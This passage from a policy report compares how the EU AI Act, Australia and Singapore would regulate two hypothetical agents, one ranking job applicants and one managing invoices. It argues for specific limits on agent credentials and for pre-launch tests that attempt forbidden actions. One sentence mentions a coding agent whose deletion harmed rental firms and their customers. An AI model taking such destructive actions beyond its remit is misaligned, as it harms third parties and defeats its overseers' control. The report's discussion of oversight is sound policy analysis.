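The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The Omnibus also gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

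On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the guidelines aren't strictly binding but will influence regulators. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* says they cover "complex or agentic systems". Under the draft, a company can't avoid the high-risk rules by dividing one decision among several agents, because regulators would assess the agents together. The consultation closed on 23 June, and it is unclear whether the Commission had adopted a final version by early December.

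These guidelines help a company find out whether the duties apply to its agent, but they don't specify how long a token should last or which tools to remove.

### One agent for job applicants and one for invoices

Suppose a retailer buys an agent to rank 300 job applicants. The agent can read their applications and write a ranked list for a manager, but it can't send emails, change files or contact any outside system. The retailer's finance team has another agent that manages invoices. It can edit and delete them, change suppliers' bank details and make payments.

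The invoice agent is far more dangerous by the measure that matters most in the refund example, because it could empty the account in an afternoon. But the AI Act treats the recruitment agent as high-risk because it lists analysing job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk uses. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but not those that profile people, and ranking candidates by their CVs would normally involve profiling.

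From December 2027, the recruitment agent's provider will therefore have to manage the agent's risks, build in logging and oversight, and assess it against the Act before selling it. The provider normally carries out this assessment itself. The retailer will have to assign a competent person to oversee the agent and tell applicants that it is using the system. If the retailer instead sets up a general-purpose assistant to rank the CVs, it can take on the provider's duties as well.

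Managing invoices isn't a listed use, so the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply to the finance agent, even if its credentials give it broad access. If the agent writes to suppliers, its provider generally has to make sure the suppliers know they are dealing with AI. Data-protection law applies to any personal data in the invoices. But the AI Act doesn't require the retailer to limit payments, log tool calls or let a person stop the agent.

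If the retailer asked the finance agent to decide which individual customers were creditworthy enough to pay later, the agent would be doing another of the tasks the Act lists as high-risk, even if its permissions stayed the same.

The EU has a good reason for its approach. A job applicant can't inspect the agent, didn't choose it and may never learn why she missed an interview. The retailer already has a reason to be careful, because it chose its invoice agent and will bear most of the loss if the agent pays the wrong people. The weakness of the approach is that an agent with powerful credentials can also harm people who had no say in its use. PocketOS's coding agent was probably not doing high-risk work under the Act, yet the deletion it carried out also harmed the rental firms and their customers.

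The Australian and Singaporean approaches come closer to judging an agent by its access. Australia's binding policy would apply to a department's use of the invoice agent if the agent's misuse or failure could cause more than insignificant harm. Under Singapore's framework, the agent would count as risky because it can make payments that are hard to reverse. The recruitment agent would also call for care, since hiring decisions matter a great deal to applicants. X0PA, a recruitment software company in one of the case studies, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection.

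### Detailed rules or flexible ones

A general duty is hard to apply to a particular credential. If the recruitment agent had an unnecessary permission to delete applications, a regulator could argue that the provider had failed to reduce a foreseeable risk, and the provider could reply that it had backups and a monitor. They might not resolve the dispute until applications had disappeared. A rule against giving a screening agent permission to delete applications would resolve it before launch, and ordinary software could check whether the agent complied.

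Detailed rules have worked this way in open banking, where banks' software enforces many of them automatically. They also help small companies, which can ask a supplier for a specific feature more easily than they can work out what "cybersecurity" requires. Flexible duties make it easy to comply only on paper. Of the 110 Australian statements, 19 repeated or paraphrased the government's wording without giving useful information about what the body did with AI.

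The best argument for flexible rules is that the technology changes faster than the law. A law that had copied MCP's March 2025 advice on registering clients would now require a method that the protocol's maintainers have deprecated. After the Commission proposed postponing the EU's high-risk deadlines, the EU took about eight months to make the change. General laws can also cover conduct that nobody foresaw, and California is relying on them in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

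However, lawmakers can be specific about results without choosing a protocol. None of MCP's revisions weakened the case for giving each agent its own identity, listing its tools, setting an expiry date for its access and ensuring someone can revoke it. A law could require these and leave the methods to technical standards, which are easier to update. The EU's AI Act already allows this, because a provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. But those standards would apply to the invoice agent only if its provider or user chose to follow them.

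Regulators would still need evidence that the limits work. In its advice on OpenClaw, IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before launch to check that the restrictions hold. For the invoice agent, a tester could use the agent's own credential to try to pay a new bank account, exceed the payment limit and delete a year of invoices. The tester would then record which attempts the systems refused. A regulator could ask for that record whatever protocol the agent used, and a company would find it harder to produce by paraphrasing the rules.
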